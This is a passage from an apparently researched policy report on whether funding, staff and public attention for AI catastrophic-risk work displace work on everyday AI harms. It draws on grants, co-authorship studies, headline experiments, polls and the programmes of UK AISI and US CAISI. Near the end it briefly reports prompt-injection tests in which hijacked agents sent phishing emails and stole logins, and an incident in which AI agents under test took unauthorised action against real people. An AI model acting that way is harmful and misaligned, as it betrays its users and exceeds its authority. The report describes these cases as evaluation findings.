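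The later record is more reassuring. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how many years. Humanity AI's $500 million followed two years later. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each in 2026, including DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. DAIR therefore still has funders, but the announcement doesn't specify how long the grant must last, so it is unclear whether DAIR is better off than in 2023.

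Funders that support both kinds of work are more informative, because they could shift money between them. Coefficient Giving has recently added some work on wider harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The programme equals at most 3% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for the year.

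The OpenAI Foundation kept its fund for community charities at $50 million while its spending on AI resilience grew from zero. The community fund might also have grown if the foundation had not started funding resilience. The foundation planned to give away about $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and if that total is fixed, more money for one programme leaves less for the others.

Displacement of the kind seen in health would be most likely in public research funding, where one government pays for both kinds of research. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million for alignment research from governments, companies and charities. Two of its backers, Schmidt Sciences and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, also helped pay for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of the divide between AI safety and AI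 ethics. A public funder with a fixed budget could cut its support for research on discrimination or privacy to pay for alignment, but there is no evidence that UK Research and Innovation has done so.

Catastrophic-risk work is unlikely to have displaced funding for work on everyday harms, because the two have separate donors, but it could still have done so indirectly. District health officers in Uganda complained that other people thought the health sector had enough money because HIV programmes were well funded. Similarly, a foundation that reads about billion-dollar AI safety budgets could decide that "AI" needs no more help, without noticing how little of the money goes to preventing fraud or discrimination. That decision would not be recorded as a cut. Philanthropic funding for work on everyday harms has grown, though its share of the total has probably fallen sharply. The evidence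 gives no sign that it would have grown faster without catastrophic-risk funders.

### Could Anthropic's money change this?

Future donations may be far larger than the sums given so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation. One per cent of the pledge would be more than twice Humanity AI's five-year budget.

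The pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's filing (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled who will receive the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that has no timetable for spending them. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

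Much of this money could go to work on AI catastrophe. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects a wave of donations to charities aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has long prioritised preventing AI catastrophe. But the same donors often support global health and animal welfare, so AI would get only part of the money.

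Some of the money also appears likely to reach more ordinary problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the founders' pledge in an essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic has committed $200 million to research and action on AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area.

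If even a small part of the founders' money went to everyday AI harms, it could exceed everything that foundations now spend on them. That would be surprising if concern about catastrophe crowds out work on everyday harms, since many of the donors became rich at a company whose founders talk a great deal about catastrophe. The money would also create a problem of independence, because groups that investigate AI companies may not want to depend on the owners of one. Foundations such as Ford might cut back just as those groups needed another funder.

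### How many people work on AI safety, and where do they come from?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related jobs. These numbers come largely from organisations' staff pages and LinkedIn, and involve a lot of guesswork. For example, the count includes 25 people at one university centre, but someone who works there thinks only about a quarter of its work concerns catastrophic risk. The count may be too low, however, for the safety teams inside large AI companies.

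Nobody has made a similar count for everyday harms, and it would be much harder. The people who handle these harms include privacy lawyers, fraud investigators, sociologists and journalists, and for many of them AI is only part of the job.

Catastrophic-risk organisations have built a large training system. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice the field's workforce in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Because there are so many junior candidates, a safety organisation can hire a new graduate without leaving an ethics group short of staff, much as the Ugandan charity could find a second health worker in villages where skilled people were available. Some rejected applicants may also look for work on everyday harms.

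Experienced people are much scarcer. Safety organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise juniors, and they want people who combine technical knowledge with an understanding of government. Nearly half of the openings at AI companies on one widely used job board for the field were for people with information security skills. Regulators need some of the same people and, judging by the health evidence, the most serious losses are likely to be among them.

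Competition for specialists is likely to become fiercer, because funding is growing much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the AI safety workforce had been growing by 20% to 30% a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to plan for "higher salaries to compete for top talent". Even if none of its money would otherwise have gone to everyday harms, it could still drive up salaries for the few specialists that both kinds of work need.

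No one knows how far this has happened. No published study compares pay at safety organisations, ethics groups and regulators, as one does for health workers in Burundi. Nor has anyone followed AI specialists from job to job, as Sherr and colleagues did with Mozambique's doctors.

The AI industry probably attracts researchers much more strongly than safety charities do. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Pollard puts Anthropic's staff at 5,300 in November 2026, nearly five times the size of the whole AI safety field in 2025. Only a small fraction of these people work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who leaves a university or regulator is therefore more likely to join a company's ordinary product work than a programme against catastrophe.

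Safety funders are trying to recruit from the same companies. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and has set up Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. When it succeeds, the direct loss is to an AI company rather than a regulator. But if the company then replaces the departing engineer with one from a university, a study that looked only at direct moves would not connect the university's loss to the programme.

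### Do the two research communities mix?

Two studies have measured how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. These fields are broader than catastrophic-risk work and work on everyday harms, because AI safety research also covers ordinary technical faults and AI ethics includes some philosophy that has little to do with harm. The studies are still the best available guide to where researchers work.

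*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both, so the two fields were about equal in size. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

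Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one community. The figure seems to leave out about half of the authors, so it may overstate how separate the communities are. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors as "mixed" because their papers used terms from both fields. The published percentages are consistent only if collaborations involving a mixed author don't count.

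Safety specialists had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics specialists had 68.2% of theirs. So for every collaboration between the two kinds of specialist, there were 2.77 within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). That means 4.92 of every 5.92 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a field. Any collaborations with mixed authors would have lowered the specialists' percentages, and the figures would no longer match.

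The separation between specialists is still real. If they had chosen co-authors at random from both groups, only about half of their collaborations would have been within their own field. But the 83.1% figure describes only specialists, and leaves out the large group of researchers counted as mixed. Some of them may barely belong in that group, since a safety researcher who once used the word "fairness" in an abstract could count as mixed.

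Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and conclude that the links are fragile. In their detailed results, which cover authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5% appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels among the same people, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, rather than from the divide between the fields.

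Chains of co-authorship are a better sign of the distance between the fields. Only 16.9% of pairs with one specialist from each field were linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers discuss, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Of the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% reject its approach outright, while 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics reject that field's approach outright. The classification is approximate, because it relies on a language model's scores. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores on 272 papers, their agreement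 with the model was only fair to moderate until they read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

### Why separation is not crowding out

Papers and co-authorship can't show whether one research field takes people or money from another. Two completely separate fields may draw on different people and money, or they may compete hard for the same students and grants. To tell which, researchers would need to know what people and funders would have done otherwise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh state that funding lies outside their analysis.

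Strong separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is, if anything, slight evidence against one kind of crowding out, in which established researchers leave ethics for better-paid safety work. Those researchers would have papers in both fields and would probably keep some old co-authors, so a large migration should produce many mixed authors and many links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller did find many mixed authors, but they did not record which field each author started in, or whether any left one for the other. Someone could find out by sorting each author's papers in their data by date.

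Even then, people who changed fields before their first publication would be missed. A computer science student who might have studied discrimination but wins a safety fellowship instead never appears as an ethics researcher. Universities could find out about such changes by asking doctoral applicants which topics they considered and which funding offers they received.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics does limit good spillovers, because people who work on everyday harms can't use a tool they don't know exists. The two fields have plenty to share. Researchers in both study how a model reaches its decisions, whether tests measure what they are meant to measure, how models can learn human values, how outsiders can audit a system, and how to remove private data from a trained model. Safety researchers use a technique called an autoencoder to find concepts inside a model, and ethics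 researchers have used it to look for bias.

The two fields are least likely to share the technical work that regulators might be able to reuse. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when someone tries to trick it, but none of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as bridging the two fields do. About three in ten of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Work on moral reasoning is useful, but it doesn't give a consumer agency tests it can run on a chatbot.

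Each field can also do damage by ignoring the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that some methods for reducing toxic language make models' predictions less fair to marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that tests only for its own kind of harm could make another kind worse without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact.

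Differences in method make cooperation harder. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on studies of people. Such studies are often the only way to measure an everyday harm such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Researchers said the main obstacles to these studies were a lack of time, money and access to participants.

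The complaint about money shows that some research on everyday harms is short of funds, but it doesn't show that safety programmes took the money. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring the two fields together, so their participants were probably unusually open to cooperation, and the gap may be wider elsewhere.

Some remedies would cost little compared with current safety budgets. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test of whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. A catastrophic-risk funder taking a diagonal approach could pay for such a test and give regulators access to it.

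## Does public attention to AI catastrophe reduce concern about everyday harms?

Attention is harder to trace than money or staff. The distraction hypothesis depends on three premises: people can attend to only so much at once, attention to AI catastrophe displaces attention to everyday AI harms rather than to unrelated subjects such as football or tax, and less attention to everyday harms leads to less action against them. Few people dispute the first premise, so most of the research tests the second.

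### The critics' case and the replies

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes the argument most bluntly. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both objections concern who sets the agenda, so surveys of public worry can only partly answer them.

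Richards and colleagues explained how the distraction might work. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects at a time. Regulators focused on superintelligence may then write rules that suit only that problem. For example, limits on openly releasing AI models might help control a dangerous system, but they could also hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

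Richards and his colleagues also expected talk of extinction to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This weakens their case about everyday AI harms, because attention taken from those subjects does not have to be taken from privacy or bias.

Other critics questioned whether extinction deserved the attention at all. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It also argued that industry leaders would shut down their data centres if they truly expected AI to kill everyone soon.

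The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accepted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason to plan for catastrophic and everyday risks together, since regulators will have to deal with both.

Defenders also suggest that different worries about the same technology may reinforce each other. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may become more suspicious of the AI that screens job applications. If so, alarm about catastrophe should raise concern about everyday harms, not lower it as the distraction hypothesis predicts.

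### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

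Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and the control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not vary between groups.

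Participants then rated outcomes that included immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Because this question might mix up probability and seriousness, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately in Study 2 how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

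| Effect of reading about existential threats | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

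The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it slightly. In Study 3, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

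The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is the result that best fits the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. After adjustment, the probability of a result at least this large by chance was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is a poor reason to dismiss the result. A much better reason for doubt is Study 3, which was larger and found a small rise. Its reported figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

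Differences in design might explain part of the gap. Study 2 included British participants, and each person rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Participants may also have been comparing immediate harms with human extinction, which would make a biased hiring decision look less significant even to someone who cares about it as much as before.

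The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had supported the distraction argument, said when these results were published that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he had seen campaigners against the two kinds of harm benefit from each other's work even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

### What a few headlines cannot show

Participants answered soon after reading five headlines. The critics worry about months of coverage, which could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people get used to it. By 2024 most participants had probably already seen warnings about extinction, so the experiment measured the effect of a little more exposure to them.

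Rating scales are also a poor way to detect competition between concerns, because a person can give extinction, fraud and discrimination nine out of ten each without having to put one first. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people to support or sign a petition for responsible AI. These measures are closer to what the critics have in mind, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

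Another limitation is that the control group saw no headlines, so the experiment shows the effect of reading about extinction in addition to what people already know. A newspaper with limited space may instead print a story about extinction in place of one about discriminatory software. Comparing the group that read about existential threats with the group that read about immediate harms would be closer to that situation.

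The experiment also did not test editors, ministers or legislators, who decide what the public hears about and which problems the government spends time on. They could neglect everyday harms even if voters remained just as worried about them.

### What people searched for

Google searches show what people look up when no researcher is questioning them. One statistical analysis used search data from January 2022 onwards, which covers the alarm about extinction in spring 2023. It estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics: four issues, five critics who focus on current harms, and five organisations that work on AI's effects on society.

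When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. These effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would move a topic from its average level of interest to a level it exceeds about 38% of the time.

Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, rose by 0.4, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. For the other ten topics, including algorithmic bias, the effect could have been zero. In total, two topics gained and two lost, roughly as expected if attention to extinction had no general effect on interest in everyday harms.

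The analysis allowed for interest in AI as a whole, but the estimates still depend on the strong assumption that nothing else affected searches for both existential risk and the other topic. If copyright lawsuits happened to make the news in months when extinction did not, searches for one would rise as searches for the other fell, and the estimates would wrongly show that attention to extinction reduced interest in copyright. Searches about copyright were in fact much higher after the alarm than before it.

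People can also be interested in a critic without being interested in the harms that critic studies. Several critics gained followers on Twitter, now X, faster during and after the alarm, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings. People who discovered Bender this way may have learned a lot about the argument over extinction but little about discrimination.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined searches over a longer period, from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low throughout, peaking when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports that a man in Belgium and two American boys, aged 14 and 16, had killed themselves after using chatbots. The largest jump came in August 2025, when searches for "AI regulation" also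 rose from close to zero.

Search trends are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but it is hard to argue from these trends that two years of warnings about extinction left the public unable to notice an everyday harm.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Climate researchers have tested a similar idea for longer. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the theory that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one danger means less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because it was a frightening new danger that arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to public opinion on climate change.

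Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions*, found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested attention and worry separately. They found support for the idea that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, but not that worry about one threat reduces worry about others.

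For AI, this suggests that Hoes and Gilardi may have tested the part of the distraction hypothesis least likely to be true. They measured worry, and people can apparently worry about several things at once. Conversation and news space are more limited, so a week of stories about extinction could leave less room for stories about fraud.

However, competition for attention should be weaker between AI risks than it was between COVID-19 and climate change, which are separate subjects with separate experts. Extinction and discrimination are both stories about AI, so a reporter who covers one is well placed to cover the other, and a reader drawn in by the first may go on to read about the second.

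### Which warnings make people want to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was a weak message, which suggests that it isn't capturing attention at the expense of everyday harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would be most likely, and which least likely, to make the person do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

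Unlike ordinary ratings, this method forces people to choose. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than those about two everyday harms, inequality and mental health. The mental health score was low mainly because of one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People seem to respond to dangers they can picture, whatever their scale. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is too abstract and that people avoid reminders of death, but they did not test these explanations.

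Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but rarely saw the threat to their jobs as political, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The test also did not measure whether reading about extinction makes a message about children less effective, as the distraction hypothesis predicts.

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to achieve this. Public anger over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help against catastrophe. They warn that this could fail if politicians stopped at superficial measures such as parental controls. Defenders of catastrophic-risk programmes usually promise a spillover in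 the other direction, in which work against catastrophe also helps protect people from everyday harms.

### Two real alarms

Experiments last minutes, but the public has experienced at least two large waves of alarm about AI. The first followed the extinction statement of May 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. That November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers again printed front-page warnings about humanity's future.

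YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that, during the summit, only 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when asked about AI, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Both figures were essentially unchanged since YouGov had last asked, even though more people had come to regard AI as a possible cause of extinction.

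The second alarm began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, according to a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). The story clearly reached far beyond people who follow AI, although views are not the same as readers.

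Americans were already worried about AI's everyday effects. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park (2026) reported in August that concern was still rising among young adults.

Americans' concerns about extinction and about particular effects of AI mostly grew together in 2025. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI, but fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

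Polls taken after the resignation found widespread fear. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) eight days later. In June, only 27% of voters had told pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because many people who think AI *could* end humanity do not think it is likely to.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, provides the best comparison of opinion before and after the resignation. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since the same question was asked in March. If fear of extinction had made people less concerned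 about everyday harms, that share should have fallen.

The question about daily life is broad, though, so people's overall opinion of AI could hold steady while their concern about fraud or discrimination declined. In the same poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This does not show that people worried more about everyday harms than about catastrophe, because humans who use AI to do harm could be terrorists as well as fraudsters.

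Other polls are consistent with this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were worried about jobs. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey in which people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money. If fear of AI is reducing any other worry, it may be worry about subjects outside AI, as Richards and colleagues partly expected, but a single survey cannot show whether such a reduction happened.

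Comparing American liberals with conservatives offers another test, because only the liberals have become more worried about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the distraction hypothesis is right, concern about everyday AI harms should have weakened among liberals compared with conservatives over those three years.

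No published poll seems to make that comparison. The closest is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans, but "risks" includes extinction. No one seems to have counted news stories about everyday AI harms before and after the resignation, either. Such a count would be more informative than another poll, because attention is probably scarcer than worry.

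### Does worry lead to action?

Losing attention to everyday harms matters only if it changes what people do, and fear of AI has so far had little effect on voters' priorities. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May to early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

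That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. The rate among everyone else was about one in 18, and because of rounding, the two rates could easily be the same. Voters who expected extinction were apparently hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority.

The alarm in September does not seem to have pushed other problems aside. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that the importance Americans gave to inflation had reached a new high. At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

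A campaigner who wants voters to care about discriminatory software is therefore competing mainly with concerns about prices, hospitals and a war. If warnings about extinction do displace concern about everyday harms, they are more likely to do so in newsrooms, ministers' offices and legislatures, where time is strictly limited, than among the public.

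## Do institutes, tests and company teams built for catastrophe also catch everyday harms?

Outsiders can't see how people in a minister's office or an AI company divide their time. But governments and companies publish some of their work, so outsiders can check whether organisations set up to prevent catastrophe also deal with fraud, discrimination or harmful chatbots.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute works on

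The British government opened its AI Security Institute (AISI) at the time of its November 2023 summit, so that sudden advances in AI would not take it by surprise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the summit was "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term questions (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

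On 14 February 2025 the government changed the word "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Quinn reports that the institute would now focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks as well as crimes such as fraud. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. The change therefore brought an everyday harm, fraud, into AISI's remit. It excluded another, because the government's announcement said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

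By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Most of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concerns hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, but one chapter covers effects on society. AISI limits that work to effects closely tied to what models can do, and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. When the companion service Character.AI broke down in June 2025, posts on its main Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal.

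AISI also studied how chatbots affect voters. About 13% of eligible voters used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as an internet search did.

Some of AISI's money goes to critics of the AI industry. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* describes funding to study how the design of AI companions encourages emotional dependence. In this case, a catastrophic-risk programme is paying for research on an everyday harm.

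UK AISI may now be doing less work on everyday harms. About six of the 30 posts on its blog from early December 2025 to 8 June 2026 dealt mainly with these harms, such as fraud, child abuse images, voice cloning and flattery by chatbots. None of the next 18 posts, up to late October, did. Blog posts are a rough measure, since research can take a year to appear. But AISI also had urgent problems in those months, including an incident in which AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These may have left less time for everyday harms, just as polio staff in Afghanistan gave little time to routine vaccination while polio was still spreading.

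### Has AISI taken money from regulators?

AISI has far more money for AI than the regulators that deal with everyday harms have received from special AI funds.

| Body or fund | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million in 2025/26 | Research and testing of advanced AI |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | £17.1 million a year | All its work, most of it unrelated to AI |
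| Regulators' AI fund, 2024 | £10 million | Separate projects at several regulators |
| Regulators' AI fund, 2025 | £2.7 million | Projects such as faster approvals |

The equality commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had been frozen since 2012, apart from a small increase expected for 2026/27 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She called the freeze a 35% cut over ten years and said the commission would do much more on AI if it could afford to.

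But the freeze began 11 years before AISI existed, so AISI did not cause it. AISI's funding comes from the science department's research budget. DSIT (2025) plans to give AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30 and lists it in the same table as the Met Office and the UK Space Agency. If the government closed AISI, the money would be more likely to go to other research than to an equality regulator. The communications regulator, Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, get most of their money from fees from companies and other organisations. Ofcom told the committee that it has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and the resources to keep up.

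The special funds for regulators have been small. Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024) reports that a House of Lords committee had just warned that existing regulators could manage AI only if they were "properly resourced and empowered". The industry group techUK said the first fund, of £10 million, would help with individual projects but did not raise regulators' overall funding. A second, smaller fund, covered in MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025), was for projects such as an AI tool to speed up clean energy approvals, according to Computing's *Peter Kyle pushes for AI regulation overhaul to boost UK business*. Such projects help regulators use AI in their own work but do little to help them police it.

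At least 13 British regulators have duties that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly. Split equally among 13, the two funds together would give each regulator less than £1 million. There is no sign that the regulators would have received more without AISI, though nobody can rule it out.

AISI could weaken protection against everyday harms if ministers treat its tests as a substitute for a regulator and so delay creating one that would cover those harms too. This effect would not show up in any budget. When members of the human rights committee asked Narayan why Britain has no system for approving AI products before release, as it has for medicines, he pointed partly to AISI, which tests models before release and helps companies reduce the risks. But AISI mostly looks for dangers to national security, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026)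 notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The committee has shown interest in creating a single AI regulator, so such a delay is a realistic possibility, but one exchange is thin evidence that it is happening.

### The American institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has moved further from everyday harms. It also worked on the risks of AI-generated images and text when it was the US AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with AISI.

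Some security tests still reveal risks to ordinary users. In September 2025 CAISI tested whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details. A bank or consumer agency could use that result.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they check the effects of their companion chatbots on children. There is no documented sign that it used CAISI's tests or staff.

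### Can tests built for weapons catch fraud?

The best example of a shared tool is a type of test that AISI first developed for laboratory science. Most tests of AI models consist of short questions. In late 2024, *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, set out a way to measure whether a model can help a scientist through a whole piece of work, such as planning and carrying out an experiment. AISI has used this format to test whether models can write workable instructions for biological procedures that could also be misused.

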